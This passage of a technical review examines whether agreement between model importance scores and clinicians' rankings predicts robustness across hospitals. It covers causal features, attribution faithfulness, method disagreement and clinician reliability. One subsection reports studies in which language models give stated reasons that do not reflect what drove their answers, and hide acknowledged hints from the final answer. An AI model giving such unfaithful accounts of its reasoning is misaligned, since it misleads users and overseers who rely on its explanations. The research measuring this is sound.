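| None | 2 | 1.5 |
| Extra noise in X, standard deviation 1 | 2 | 1.75 |
| Extra noise in X, standard deviation 2 | 2 | 2.5 |
| Average of C₁ rises by 2 | 6 | 2.5 |

Extra noise in X increases the error of the model that uses X by a quarter of the noise's variance. That model still has the lower error until the standard deviation of the extra noise reaches about 1.4. Since the noise could in principle be unlimited, the model without X has the lower worst-case error for this kind of change. But when patients at the new hospital are sicker in a way nobody recorded, leaving out X increases the error, because X is the only input that reflects the difference.

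Zuo and Wang therefore propose choosing the inputs separately for each new setting, using features of its unlabelled data. For example, extra noise in X would raise its variance and weaken its correlation with C₂. They also prove that if a change in the unrecorded cause and a change in X affect the inputs in the same way, no summary of those inputs can show whether to keep X. Their method produced only small gains on census income data.

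### Replies to the causal-features study

Reddy, Rubio-Madrigal and colleagues give the most developed explanation of Nastl and Hardt's results in *When Shift Happens* (2025), which appeared at the machine-learning conference ICLR in 2026. They attribute the results to hidden confounders whose distribution differs between domains, such as intubation in the Boston data on oxygen ratios. When the distribution of a confounder changes, the relation between the recorded causes and the outcome can change too, even though the underlying biology stays the same. Adding inputs that carry information about the confounder then makes the relation more stable, whether or not those inputs are causes.

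Reddy and colleagues retrained five kinds of model on eight datasets, including readmission, using Nastl and Hardt's three selections of features. The table gives the average percentage accuracy in the new domains.

| Learning method | Causal | Arguably causal | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| XGBoost | 69.9 | 76.7 | 77.0 |
| Neural network | 69.7 | 73.8 | 73.3 |
| Group DRO (minimises loss in the worst-off group) | 69.6 | 73.5 | 72.3 |
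| IRM (seeks relations that hold in every domain) | 61.2 | 63.0 | 64.9 |
| VREx (seeks similar loss in every domain) | 56.6 | 63.5 | 63.1 |

Adding arguably causal inputs to the causal ones raises accuracy by 1.8 to 6.9 points. Adding the remaining inputs changes accuracy by −1.2 to +1.9 points, and three of the five methods do slightly better without them. These averages come without margins of error and from randomly chosen settings, so differences of half a point mean little. Still, the results qualify the claim that more inputs are always better. XGBoost had the highest accuracy with every selection of inputs and gained slightly from the remaining ones. Abbavaram, Verma and colleagues (2026) argue in *Boosting for Predictive Sufficiency* that boosted trees such as XGBoost are better suited to hidden confounding than methods designed for new domains.

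The evidence that hidden confounding is at work in the readmission data is less secure. Reddy and colleagues measured four kinds of shift as mutual information, which is how much knowing one quantity tells about another. Write X for the inputs, Y for the outcome and E for the domain. The change in the relation between inputs and outcome is I(Y;E|X), and the rules of probability tie it to the other three:

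I(Y;E|X) = I(X;E|Y) + I(Y;E) − I(X;E)

For readmission, the published values on the right side of the equation are 0.107, 0.068 and 0.097, so the left side should be 0.078. The published value is 2.032, but a yes-or-no outcome can contain at most one bit of information. The relation may well differ between domains, but the estimate greatly overstates the difference. A difference would not prove hidden confounding, because hospitals may treat the same patients differently.

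*A Shift in Perspective on Causality in Domain Generalization* (2025) criticises how Nastl and Hardt selected causal inputs. Several of the inputs they called causal have an unstable relation to the outcome across domains, while some non-causal inputs are stable, and Nastl and Hardt did not check stability before choosing. On this view, their experiments show that the assumptions behind causal prediction failed in these datasets. The same criticism applies to expert agreement, because clinicians who rank words from medical knowledge don't check whether the links are stable across hospitals.

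Others blame the benchmarks. Zuo and Wang cite an argument by Salaudeen and colleagues that many of these datasets favour ordinary training because their shifts leave the useful spurious correlations intact. If so, the 16 tasks show that such correlations often survive a change of domain, but not what happens when one breaks. Nastl and Hardt themselves say causal methods may prove useful for predicting deaths from pneumonia outside hospital, where the asthma pattern would no longer hold, and for predicting deaths in hospital after a change in the record-keeping system.

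Some recent papers report gains from using causal information. *CAFE* (2026), which uses approximate causal structure to guide how it builds new inputs, kept 91.4% to 95.2% of its original performance on US census data when it moved from California to Texas or Ohio, or from 2014 to 2018. In two of those three shifts, a rival method that builds inputs from correlations did worse than a model using the raw data. Under artificial shifts, the strongest such rivals lost three to four times as much performance as *CAFE*, but those shifts were designed to leave the causal mechanism intact, which favours a causal method. *Causally-Guided Diffusion for Stable Feature Selection* (2026) also reports better predictions on new data. It selects inputs for low average error and little variation in error across the training environments, which measures stability without requiring expert opinion about which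 inputs should matter.

*Causally-informed Deep Learning towards Explainable and Generalizable Outcomes Prediction in Critical Care* (2025) trained models on patients aged 75 or younger and tested them on older ones. It also trained models on admissions before 2014 and tested them on later ones. A model restricted to variables that an algorithm had identified as causal predicted well for the older patients. A version that also used the other variables did better and beat the competing methods in most cases.

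A few labelled patients from the new hospital can help decide which inputs to keep. Kostin, Jalaldoust and colleagues (2026), in *How Useful is Causal Invariance for Domain Adaptation in Finite-Sample Settings?*, give the example of predicting skin cancer in a population with a different skin tone. One group of symptoms looks different in the new population, and a second group may or may not have changed. Using only the causes of the disease is safe, but adding the second group improves prediction if it has not changed.

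For linear models, they prove that choosing reliably between such options requires a number of labelled patients roughly proportional to 1/Δ, where Δ is the difference in error between the options. Halving the difference roughly doubles the number required. Large shifts tend to produce large differences, so causal knowledge is most useful when the new population is very unlike the old one. When the options perform almost equally, no method can reliably pick the better one from a small sample, but a wrong choice adds little error.

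### Why clinicians would not choose only causes

Nastl and Hardt's causal inputs for diabetes are sex, education, marital status and former smoking. They class obesity as arguably causal rather than causal, because insulin treatment can itself cause weight gain. They class high blood pressure and heart disease as anti-causal, because diabetes makes them more likely. A clinician diagnosing diabetes would take all three seriously too, and much of diagnosis is reasoning from the signs of a disease back to the disease.

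Adding anti-causal inputs improved accuracy in new domains in all five tasks that had such inputs. Models that used only these inputs did no better than a constant prediction in the original domains, and in two tasks they did extremely badly in the new ones. The inputs helped only when combined with others. The poor results for purely causal models are therefore not evidence against the features that clinicians endorse.

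The arguably causal selection matches clinical opinion more closely, but it is a weak test in some of the tasks most similar to the readmission study. It leaves out only 4 of 46 inputs for readmission and 1 of 40 for sepsis, so it could hardly change a model's accuracy much. The two intensive care tasks are more informative because the selection removes about 6,000 of 7,491 inputs and the medical practitioner helped to make it. In both, models that kept all the inputs were still at least as accurate in new domains, within the margin of error.

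Even these two tasks test the effect of deleting inputs, which is a cruder intervention than choosing a model by whether experts agree with how it ranks them. A readmission model can use thousands of words and still rank "dementia" above "blood". Deleting an input removes its useful information along with its misleading information, whereas a developer can choose the finished model with the better ranking without deleting anything. The closest test of that choice is Ferreira and colleagues' comparison between random seeds. Plausibility did not predict performance on new data in that comparison, but the texts were film reviews.

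## Does an importance score show what the model relies on?

An importance score is an estimate and can be wrong. Ferreira and colleagues showed that training can change a model's importance scores while barely changing what the model relies on. Attribution methods can also produce misleading scores when nobody has trained the model to change them, and some of these errors look exactly like a disagreement between the model and clinicians.

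### Why human opinion cannot validate an attribution method

Jacovi and Goldberg warn against judging an attribution method's faithfulness by whether its rankings look sensible. People cannot tell by looking whether an explanation is faithful, because if they understood the model they would not need the explanation. Human-marked answers don't help either, since they record what a model ought to use. If a readmission model depends on "care plan reviewed", a faithful method will rank the phrase high and clinicians will find the ranking implausible. A developer who rejects the method for that reason, and tries others until one produces a sensible list, loses the warning that checking for expert agreement is supposed to provide.

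Wang and Wang set out the four possible combinations, assuming that a metric rewards explanations that look right to people:

| | Faithful explanation | Unfaithful explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Model uses sensible inputs | High score | Low score |
| Model uses inputs that people would not | Low score | Uncertain |

They also built an extreme example of a model that relies on inputs people would not use. They made changes to photographs that were too small for people to notice, so that an untrained network classified 99.96% of the altered photographs correctly, compared with 0.10% of the originals. A faithful explanation of that network need not highlight the objects people see in the pictures.

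*Why is plausibility surprisingly problematic as an XAI criterion?* (2023) argues that plausibility in explainable AI (XAI) depends on both the model and the attribution method, so it measures the model only when the method stays fixed and is faithful. The readmission study used one method for both of its models but didn't test whether the score was equally faithful to the language model and to XGBoost. Popular methods may also favour agreement because they were selected for plausibility. The 2023 paper cites a review in which 68 of 181 papers with quantitative evaluations used plausibility as a criterion, and a survey in which 32% of 25 practitioners chose a method for its plausibility.

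### How a correct calculation can produce a misleading rank

A list of word scores treats the words' contributions as independent, which Jacovi and Goldberg call the linearity assumption. Redundant words violate this assumption. Suppose a model predicts a 30% risk of readmission if a note contains "dementia", "Alzheimer's" or both, and 10% if it contains neither. In a note with both words, replacing either one leaves the prediction at 30%, so each gets a sensitivity score of zero. Replacing both would lower the prediction by 20 points, and Shapley values would give each word 10 points. Clinicians who rank both words near the top would therefore seem to disagree with the model under sensitivity scores but agree with it under Shapley values.

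Correlation can also cause a method to credit one input with another's effect. *GRANITE* (Herbinger, Laberge and colleagues, 2026) analyses a model whose output includes the terms X₃ + 2X₄. X₃ is +1 or −1 with equal probability, and X₄ varies around X₃ with a standard deviation of 1. To score X₄, a method has to fill in values for X₃. If it draws them from the whole population, an X₄ of 1 contributes 2 to the output. If it draws them only from cases with the same X₄, most have an X₃ of +1, and the contribution is 2.76. The extra 0.76 is the average X₃ in those cases, so X₄ would receive it even if the model ignored X₄. Drawing from the whole population avoids this error, but it combines values that rarely occur together, so it tests the model on unrealistic patients.

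Replacing words in a note carries the same risk, because the word's score then includes the effect of an unnatural sentence on the model. When Wang and Wang masked pixels in images, a network's performance fell faster with random pixels than with those ranked most important by Grad-CAM, a widely used attribution method. This is probably because scattered gaps make a photograph unlike anything in the training data, rather than because a random ranking is better at identifying the pixels the network relies on.

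A word can get a higher importance score in a model that ignores negation. Suppose a model predicts 20% for a note with "new metastasis", 8% for one with "no metastasis", and 10% for either note once a neutral word replaces "metastasis". The changes are −10 and +2 points, so their average size is 6 points. A second model ignores the word "no" and predicts 20% for both notes. Both of its changes are −10 points, so their average size is 10. Clinicians rank "metastasis" high, so the second model could agree with them more, even though it misreads negated sentences. Keeping the signs when averaging would not reveal the fault unless the developer scored the negated notes separately.

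Averaging over patients can hide an input's effect. An example from Herbinger and colleagues includes the term 3X₁X₂, where X₂ is +1 for half of the patients and −1 for the rest. For a patient with an X₁ of 1, this term is +3 or −3 depending on X₂. A method that averages over X₂ before scoring X₁ gives zero, while one that measures the effect of X₁ at each patient's own value of X₂ gives 3 or −3. When Herbinger and colleagues split the patients by X₂, the two methods agree within each group. The readmission study ignored the sign of each effect, so effects could not cancel, but averaging could still dilute them. A word that moves the prediction by 10 points in one note out of 20 and no others scores 0.5, below a word that moves every prediction by 0.6 points.

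### Disagreement between methods on the same model

Different attribution methods often give different rankings, which suggests that these problems are not rare in practice. For *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022) interviewed 25 data scientists who use such methods, and 21 had often found that methods disagreed about the same prediction. One described a loan refusal in which bankruptcy counted towards the refusal under one method and against it under another.

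The researchers then applied six methods to the same models. Four use gradients, and the other two are LIME and KernelSHAP. LIME removes random sets of words from a text, records the model's predictions, and fits a linear model to them. The linear model's weights are the importance scores. KernelSHAP, one of a family of methods known as SHAP, estimates Shapley values from a sample of word combinations.

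Krishna and colleagues measured agreement in several ways. Feature agreement is the share of the top k features that two methods have in common, and rank agreement is the share that are also in the same position. If one method orders four words A, B, C, D and another orders them D, A, B, C, feature agreement is 1, rank agreement is 0 and the Spearman correlation is −0.2.

On a model that sorts news articles by topic, rank agreement over the top 11 words, a quarter of the average text, was below 0.1 for most pairs of methods. That measure is very strict, and random orderings would score about 0.02. The Spearman correlation over all words, which is more comparable with the readmission study, was about 0.4 to 0.6 between LIME and the other methods, and 0.2 to 0.4 between KernelSHAP and the others. Two methods can therefore disagree about one model about as much as the readmission models disagreed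 with clinicians, where the correlations were 0.58 and 0.13. The comparison is loose, because the news figures describe single predictions and some disagreement may average out over thousands of notes.

Agreement between methods also depends on the size of the units they score. For images, LIME and KernelSHAP had a correlation of 0.90 when they scored large regions, but two gradient methods that scored individual pixels had a correlation of 0.001. In 86% of responses to a later survey question about resolving such disagreements, practitioners either used an arbitrary rule, such as choosing a favourite method, or said they didn't know what to do.

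Newer work also finds that importance methods can rank features differently. In a credit-risk model, *Accurate Ensembles, Fragile Narratives* (2026) found that SHAP and LIME shared eight of their top ten features, but the Spearman correlation between their rankings of those eight was only 0.52, and LIME's top feature ranked eleventh under SHAP. *Metamorphic Testing with the Rashomon Set* (2026) compared explanations across equally good models. LIME almost always picked the same top feature, while SHAP preserved more of the variation between models. If a method gives every model nearly the same ranking, the models would also score nearly the same on agreement with clinicians.

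Two methods can disagree without either being wrong. Sarpong and Commey point out that many published comparisons involve methods that compute different quantities, such as a gradient and a Shapley value, so there is no reason to expect the same answer. They consider a disagreement informative only if the methods explain the same output, use the same baseline, and alter inputs in the same way. But if one method ranks features differently when a developer reruns it with identical settings, that method is unstable.

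### Importance scores on hospital data

Discharge summaries are long, repetitive and full of formatting, which makes it hard to explain a model's predictions word by word. In *Challenges in Explaining Pretrained Clinical Text Classifiers*, Miok, Klemen and colleagues (2025) trained a language model to predict whether a patient's stay was longer than the median. They used 467 discharge summaries of patients with kidney stones from MIMIC-IV, a successor to the database used in the readmission study. LIME then scored how much each word contributed to the model's prediction.

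When LIME's ten highest-ranked words were removed one at a time from 20 test notes, the model's confidence usually fell sharply after the first one or two removals and changed little after the third or fourth. LIME had evidently found some words that the model used, but most of its top ten mattered little. This is a problem for a Spearman correlation over dozens of words, because it gives the lower ranks as much weight as the top few.

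The words that LIME chose most often included underscores, numbers, "no", "and" and "Your". Miok and colleagues attribute these choices to the words' frequency or position and treat them as a weakness of LIME. But the model may have used these words. In these notes, underscores replace names and dates removed to protect privacy, and a longer stay may well produce more of them. "Your" probably comes from instructions to the patient. Removing such words from the chart left "pain", "blood" and "cystoscopy", which looks more sensible but may hide what the model relies on.

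They also wrote a short artificial note and had LIME create 500 versions with words missing. The model predicted a long stay with a probability above 0.75 for 86 of them, many of which were barely readable. This shows how far LIME's altered texts can stray from real notes, although the original, a few lines about a patient with chest pain and no kidney stones, was already unusual for this model. The paper also lists instability as a fault of LIME, because LIME samples at random, but it did not measure how much the scores changed between runs. It did not test SHAP.

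Miok, Škrlj and colleagues (2025) tried to improve the explanations in *TT-XAI*, a companion paper on the same patients. They allowed LIME to alter only words that a keyword program or a medical-term program had picked out, then removed the top-ranked words step by step and measured the area under the curve of the model's predicted probability. A lower area means the removed words mattered more. The area fell from 0.742 with ordinary LIME to 0.668 with the restricted version, averaged over 20 correctly classified long stays, with no margin of error reported.

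The restricted version may well be more faithful on this test, but it also makes the explanations more plausible by design. LIME cannot detect reliance on an underscore if it never alters one. If a developer compared the restricted version's output with clinicians' rankings, part of the agreement would come from the list of permitted words.

In *Elucidating Discrepancy in Explanations of Predictive Models Developed Using EMR*, Brankovic, Huang and colleagues compared explanations with expert knowledge, using electronic medical records (EMR) from two Australian hospitals. They trained a logistic regression, an XGBoost model and a neural network to predict whether a child would be readmitted within 30 days and, separately, whether an adult's condition would trigger a red-flag alert within eight hours. They compared the regression's coefficients with scores from SHAP and Deep Taylor Decomposition,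 which traces a neural network's output back through its layers to the inputs.

All three rankings for readmission put the number of earlier inpatient stays first, but SHAP's published top five shared three features with the regression's and only one with Deep Taylor Decomposition's. The regression's top five included only one of the five predictors that senior health administrators had named as important. According to the paper, the other two methods each included at least three, but SHAP's published list seems to contain only two, earlier stays and length of stay. For deteriorating adults, Deep Taylor Decomposition put level of consciousness first, which makes clinical sense, while the other two put length of stay first.

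Brankovic and colleagues give several reasons for the discrepancies. Important information may be missing from the records or wrong. When inputs are closely related, different models may pick different ones. Training minimises prediction error, so a model can miss links that matter clinically. SHAP can also be wrong when features are highly correlated. The study cannot show how much each reason contributed, because it seems to have applied a different method to each type of model.

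### When a language model states its own reasons

Clinicians can also ask a large language model to explain its answer in words. Agarwal, Tanneru and Lakkaraju (2024), in *Faithfulness vs. Plausibility*, argued that training on human text and human feedback makes such explanations convincing without ensuring that they reflect how the model reached the answer. Researchers can test an explanation by removing a stated reason from the input and checking whether the answer changes.

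On medical questions, the stated reasons often fail this test. *Walk the Talk?* (2025) describes a question on which removing the patient's mental status had the largest effect on Claude 3.5 Sonnet's answers, yet the model's explanations never mentioned it. *Right Answer, Wrong Reason* (2026) removed the concepts that clinical models had cited and found that only 19.2% of 156 symptoms and 31.8% of 170 anatomical concepts affected the answer. These figures may understate how often the models relied on the concepts they cited, because redundancy affects this test as well. In one case, removing the mention of a child's unusual physical features made no difference, but the text also named DiGeorge syndrome, which often causes such features, so the model could have used either.

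Other researchers add a misleading hint to a question and examine the cases in which the model follows it. *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026) analysed 10,506 such cases from 12 models that write out their reasoning before they answer. In 55.4% of them, the reasoning acknowledged the hint but the answer shown to the user did not. The rate ranged from 19.6% for Qwen3.5-27B to 94.7% for Step-3.5-Flash. The reasoning text is therefore better evidence than the final explanation, but it is still not dependable. *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (2026) cites an earlier study in which reasoning models acknowledged relying on a hint less than 20% of the time.

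Planted hints are artificial, so Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026), in *Would this change your answer?*, investigated unexpected behaviour in ordinary use. For example, Gemma-3-27B misstated the range of a random-number function in 26 of 30 attempts. Renaming the function's parameters from "max" and "min" to "a" and "b" reduced this to 1 in 30. The researchers tested three tools that interpret a model's internal activity, but none helped another AI system predict which edits would change the model's behaviour. They also found unfaithful written reasoning in cases without a planted hint.

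Comparing clinicians' reasons with a model's stated reasons would therefore be a poor way to measure expert agreement, because a model trained on a lot of medical text can generate the reasons a clinician would give regardless of how it reached its answer.

### Which disagreements could the method alone produce?

In the readmission study, a high sensitivity score is stronger evidence about what the model relies on than a low one. XGBoost's high rank for "increase" means that its predictions changed when other words replaced "increase", although the substitutes may have caused some of the change. XGBoost may still use information about cancer despite its low ranks for "tumor" and "pancreatic", because the same notes probably contain related words that kept its predictions stable when those two were replaced.

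The method may also suit one model better than the other. A decision tree changes its output only when an input crosses a threshold, so replacing one of several copies of a word will often have no effect. A language model's output usually shifts at least slightly after any edit to its input text. This difference could partly explain why XGBoost's scores were so small and its ranking so uncertain.

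| Measured disagreement | How the method could cause it | Check |
|---|---|---|
| An important word ranks too low | Related words or other copies keep the prediction stable | Replace them all together |
| A trivial word ranks too high | The edited text is unnatural, or the substitute has its own effect | Use only natural substitutes, and edit random words in the same notes for comparison |
| Words with similar scores appear in the wrong order | Random substitutes or deletions add noise | Repeat with new random draws and report the spread |
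| A word that matters to a few patients ranks low | Averaging dilutes its effect | Score subgroups separately and keep the sign |
| One model agrees with clinicians better than another | The method is more faithful to one type of model | Apply a second method to both models, with the same output and substitutes |

*XALIGN* (2026) treats agreement between methods as a sign that an explanation is reliable. This is reasonable if the methods have different weaknesses, but two methods that each replace one word at a time will both miss redundant words. A developer can also test the sensitivity score on a simple linear model of the same notes, whose weights show exactly how much each word counts. Wang and Wang used linear models as a benchmark for this reason. If the score fails to recover the order of the known weights, its ranking of words in a more complex model deserves little trust. If it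 does recover the order, that is only partly reassuring, because a linear model has no interactions between words.

*Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (Shanklin, Němeček and Biega, 2026) shows that common tests of faithfulness can also conflict, ranking the same two explanations in opposite orders. Sufficiency measures how far the prediction falls when only the highlighted words remain, and comprehensiveness measures how far it falls when those words are removed. In the note with both "dementia" and "Alzheimer's", suppose an explanation highlights only "dementia". The prediction stays at 30% whether that word is kept alone or removed. This is a perfect result for sufficiency, but comprehensiveness would give the same result for a word the model never used.

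Shanklin and colleagues argue that the right test of an explanation depends on what people take it to mean. Someone who uses expert agreement to look for spurious cues wants to know whether the prediction would change if the cue disappeared or stopped matching the outcome. The closest test for the template phrase "care plan reviewed" is to delete the whole phrase from real notes that contain it, add it to similar notes that don't, and record the direction and size of each change in the prediction.

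## How good a yardstick is the clinicians' ranking?

Even if the importance scores are perfectly faithful, the clinicians' ranking they are compared with may be wrong, and different clinicians may rank the features differently.

### How well clinicians predict readmission

*Man vs. Machine* compared clinicians with a model that estimates readmission risk from electronic records. At an urban hospital, 106 internal medicine clinicians rated the risk for 1,183 hospital stays on a five-point scale. Patients were readmitted within 30 days after 20.8% of the stays. The clinicians and the model both had a C-statistic (the same as AUROC for a yes-or-no outcome) of 0.66.

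The clinicians and the model made different errors. When the researchers divided the predictions into low and high risk, the clinicians identified 43.9% of the 246 readmissions (about 108) and the model identified 75.2% (about 185). But the clinicians correctly rated 79.0% of the other stays as low-risk, with about 197 false alarms, compared with 48.9% and about 479 false alarms for the model. Part of this contrast depends only on the cutoff between low and high risk used for each. Combining the two predictions raised the C-statistic to 0.70, which is better evidence of a real difference, because each must have included information the other lacked or avoided errors the other made.

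These results give a hospital no general reason to side with its clinicians when they disagree with a model. They also don't show that clinicians are ignorant about risk factors, because readmission is hard for anyone to predict. In *Temporal Island Sparse Autoencoders for Interpreting Clinical Time-Series Models*, Yeo, Kang and colleagues (2026) trained five kinds of model on the first 48 hours of intensive care records. The models' AUROCs were between 0.61 and 0.65 for readmission, but about 0.86 or 0.87 for death in hospital.

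A clinician can know a risk factor's effect exactly and still predict individual patients' outcomes poorly. Suppose that half of all patients have a condition that raises the risk of readmission from 15% to 30%, and that nothing else affects the risk. A clinician who knows this will correctly rank the condition first, but their predictions can't achieve an AUROC above 0.61. Clinicians' rankings can therefore deserve more trust than their predictions about individuals. For instance, the clinicians who judged rules about children on ventilators did fairly well at ordering groups of patients by their success rates.

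Marwaha, Choi and colleagues (2026) point out in *The Paradox of Dissonant Predictions* that an algorithm can outperform physicians only by sometimes conflicting with their judgement. A hospital that always picks the model that agrees best with its clinicians may therefore reject the one that could correct their mistakes.

None of these comparisons measures whether clinicians know which links will hold at another hospital, and the robustness argument depends most on that knowledge. The clinicians in *Man vs. Machine* were judging patients at their own hospital.

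### Do clinicians agree with one another?

Yeo and colleagues also asked four board-certified specialists, each with at least ten years of experience, to compare explanations of a model's predictions about deaths in intensive care. A language model wrote two explanations for each of 50 patients. One used clinical concepts, such as acute kidney injury, that the researchers' method had found inside the prediction model, and the other used a list of important measurements from integrated gradients. The specialists chose the better explanation on three criteria or declared a tie.

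Fleiss' kappa measures agreement among several raters beyond what chance would produce. It is (P − Pₑ) / (1 − Pₑ), where P is the share of rater pairs that agree and Pₑ is the share expected if the raters gave each answer as often as they did overall but assigned the answers to cases at random. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. The percentages below follow from the kappas and the number of times each specialist chose each answer.

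| Criterion | Agreement expected by chance | Actual agreement | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identifies clinical concepts | 51% | 53% | 0.04 |
| Helps a clinician decide what to do | 36% | 48% | 0.18 |
| Reflects the model's analysis | 40% | 36% | −0.06 |

Some of the disagreement was about when to declare a tie. On the last criterion, one specialist declared a tie for 45 of the 50 pairs and another never did. Yeo and colleagues note that when two specialists each preferred one method to the other on clinical concepts, they agreed 68% of the time. But about three-quarters of those choices favoured the same method, so they would have agreed about 65% of the time by chance.

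The panel had a clear overall preference, even though its members barely agreed about individual cases. On clinical concepts, the majority favoured the new method for 39 patients and integrated gradients for four, with seven ties.

We cannot use these kappas to estimate how well clinicians would agree on a ranking of words. Judging whether "dementia" matters more than "mother" is a clearer task than choosing between two fluent paragraphs, so clinicians probably agree on it more. Agreement also varies by item, as it did between the rules about children on ventilators.

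### The ceiling on a model's score

Disagreement among clinicians limits how well any model can agree with them. If another panel would have produced a somewhat different ranking, part of the ranking is noise, and no model can match noise except by luck. The standard formula for this effect is

r_observed = r_true × √(R_c × R_m)

Here r_true is the correlation the model's ranking and the clinicians' ranking would have if both were free of noise. R_c is the reliability of the clinicians' ranking, meaning the expected correlation between the average rankings of two similar panels. R_m is the reliability of the model's importance scores, which is below 1 if the scores vary with the random choice of replacement words. Since r_true is at most 1, the expected ceiling on the observed correlation is √(R_c × R_m). The formula assumes that the errors in the two rankings are independent, and it is only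 approximate for rank correlations.

A panel's reliability depends on its size k and on r, the average correlation between two of its members:

R_c = kr / (1 + (k − 1)r)

Suppose three clinicians rank the words and each pair of rankings correlates at 0.4. The average ranking then has a reliability of 1.2 / 1.8, or 0.67, so the ceiling for noise-free model scores is √0.67, or 0.82. If the model's scores have a reliability of 0.8, the ceiling drops to 0.73. The table assumes noise-free scores.

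| Correlation between two clinicians | Ceiling with 3 clinicians | Ceiling with 15 clinicians |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.65 | 0.89 |
| 0.4 | 0.82 | 0.95 |
| 0.6 | 0.90 | 0.98 |
| 0.8 | 0.96 | 0.99 |

The readmission study published only the average of its three clinicians' scores, so the ceiling set by their agreement with one another is unknown. If each pair of clinicians had correlated at 0.4, each clinician's ranking would have correlated at about 0.48 with the average of the other two. The language model correlated at 0.5754 with the average of all three, which would correspond to about 0.53 with an average of two. The model would then have agreed with the clinicians slightly better than they agreed with one another, and its remaining disagreement would be poor evidence of a fault.

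All models compared with the same panel have the same ceiling, apart from differences in R_m, so noise among the clinicians cannot explain why XGBoost scored so much lower than the language model. The noise matters more for a fixed standard, such as rejecting any model with a correlation below 0.7, because that threshold could be easy to reach with one panel and impossible with another.

Adding clinicians raises the ceiling by averaging out errors that differ from person to person. It doesn't remove errors they share, so a panel with a common mistaken belief will look highly reliable. *I Can’t Believe It’s Not Safer* found a related problem in a much larger group, 736 clinicians in more than 28 countries who gave 18,685 preferences between the outputs of 13 clinical language models. Some models that the clinicians often preferred still had substantial rates of clinically meaningful failures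 in accuracy and harmfulness.

### Do clinicians know what they rely on?

A ranking records what clinicians say matters, which may differ from what drives their decisions. Psychologists study this difference using judgment analysis. They show a physician many case descriptions that vary in details such as age and blood pressure, and ask for a risk estimate or a treatment decision for each. A regression on the answers then gives each detail an implied weight, much as a surrogate model does for a classifier. The physician separately states how much each detail counts, often by dividing 100 points among the details.

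A physician might give 30 points to earlier hospital stays, 25 each to heart failure and kidney disease, and 20 to living alone. The regression might put 60% of the weight on earlier stays, 25% on heart failure, 10% on kidney disease and 5% on living alone. Studies in this literature, many of them decades old, usually find this kind of mismatch. A few details account for most of a person's judgements, but the stated weights are more even and exaggerate the minor details.

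The implied weights are also an imperfect standard. If earlier stays and heart failure usually occur together in the cases, the regression cannot separate their effects well. A few dozen cases also give imprecise weights. A physician may use a detail only in combination with another, which a simple regression misses. Importance scores for models have largely the same problems.

Clinicians' poor self-insight would be less of a problem if they used medical knowledge to rank words by what should matter, instead of describing their own habits. But then their success at predicting outcomes would not show that the ranking is good, because their predictions may depend on judgements that the ranking leaves out. Stated knowledge can predict very poorly, as in the extreme case of the expert whose written conditions caught none of the recorded events among cancer patients. Developers could check a ranking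 more directly by turning the clinicians' scores into a simple risk formula and measuring how well it predicts outcomes at two hospitals. If the formula failed at the second hospital, agreement with the ranking would be weak evidence that a model will succeed there.

### Relevant sentences in medical questions

*MedPAIR* (Hao, Alhamoud and colleagues, 2025) asked 36 physician trainees to judge information in context. They answered multiple-choice medical questions and then labelled every sentence of the patient's description as highly relevant, of low relevance or irrelevant. GPT-4o labelled the sentences under the same instructions. For three open models, the study used ContextCite, an attribution method that estimates how much each sentence affects the model's answer.

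The project's website puts the dataset at 2,000 questions, while the abstract of *MedPAIR* for the NeurIPS conference gives 1,300. The trainees probably started with the larger number, since the researchers discarded labels from anyone who had answered the question wrongly and could use only questions with at least one remaining set of labels. The 1,300 consist of 193, 582, 207 and 318 questions from four sources. Trainees answered only 248 of these again after less relevant sentences were removed. The website also pools results over 933 questions without explaining how they were chosen.

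The language models often disagreed with the trainees about relevance. In a question about a 29-year-old woman with low back pain, the trainees and GPT-4o both gave low relevance to the sentence about her new job, which involved walking several miles a day, but ContextCite rated it highly relevant to Llama-70B's answer. These two models' results are different kinds of evidence, because GPT-4o labeled the sentences itself and its labels may not match what it relied on. The trainees' labels can also hide disagreement, because the averaging rule classed a sentence as highly relevant when one trainee called it highly relevant and two gave it low relevance.

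Hao and colleagues then removed every sentence that the trainees had labeled as irrelevant or of low relevance. The table gives the percentage of questions that the best and the weakest of the four language models answered correctly after the removal. The last row weights each source by its number of questions.

| Source | GPT-4o, full text | GPT-4o, shortened | Qwen-14B, full text | Qwen-14B, shortened |
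|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU (precision medicine) | 95.6 | 96.4 | 69.8 | 66.3 |
| JAMA Clinical Challenge | 68.5 | 78.7 | 51.4 | 52.8 |
| MedBullets | 74.5 | 84.1 | 40.9 | 44.2 |
| MedXpertQA | 16.4 | 41.2 | 18.9 | 21.1 |
| All 1,300 questions | 60.7 | 73.0 | 44.5 | 45.7 |

GPT-4o gained 12 points overall and Qwen-14B about one. The published pooled figure for GPT-4o before the removal, 39.3%, would make its gain 34 points, but that figure is inconsistent with the results for the four sources. The trainees improved from 48.3% to 67.2% on the mix of questions they answered again. Either the extra sentences had distracted them or the shortened questions had become easier for another reason.

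One such reason is that the labels hint at the correct answer. Only trainees who had answered correctly contributed labels, and their instructions were to give low relevance to findings that merely ruled out other diagnoses. The shortened text therefore tends to point towards the correct answer, and nobody could prepare a new patient's notes that way without already knowing the diagnosis. But the hint can't explain the whole gain. On MedXpertQA, GPT-4o gained almost as much when the researchers chose the sentences using ContextCite scores from Qwen-72B (24.6 points) as when they used the trainees' labels (24.8), although Qwen-72B answered only 16.2% of those questions correctly.

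The physicians' labels also weren't clearly better than a model's. When GPT-4o's own labels determined which sentences to remove, it gained 1.8, 10.4 and 8.6 points on the other three sources, about the same as with the trainees' labels. Some of the removed sentences may have been useful. Depending on the source, Qwen-14B answered between 8.8% and 18.5% of questions correctly from the full text but incorrectly after the sentences were removed.

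The experiment measured accuracy on shortened versions of the same questions, not robustness to distribution shift. It included no new hospital or population, and the researchers did not test whether models that agreed more with the trainees performed better in other settings. At most, it shows that distracting text makes some models less accurate.

Older experiments outside medicine were less favourable to human judgements of relevance. Carton, Rathore and Tan (2020), in *Evaluating and Characterizing Human Rationales*, gave four kinds of model only the parts of a text that people had marked as the reason for its label, which often changed the prediction. In five of the six datasets, the predictions of RoBERTa, the most accurate model, changed more than those of logistic regression or a random forest.

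Some markings were incomplete. For the claim that the album *No Way Out* came out in 1997, an annotator marked the sentence with the release date but not the one with the title. In four of the datasets, people marked individual words, so the remaining text was often an unnatural fragment, which may have hurt the language model most. Even so, a model that uses more of a text than people mark may need the extra information.

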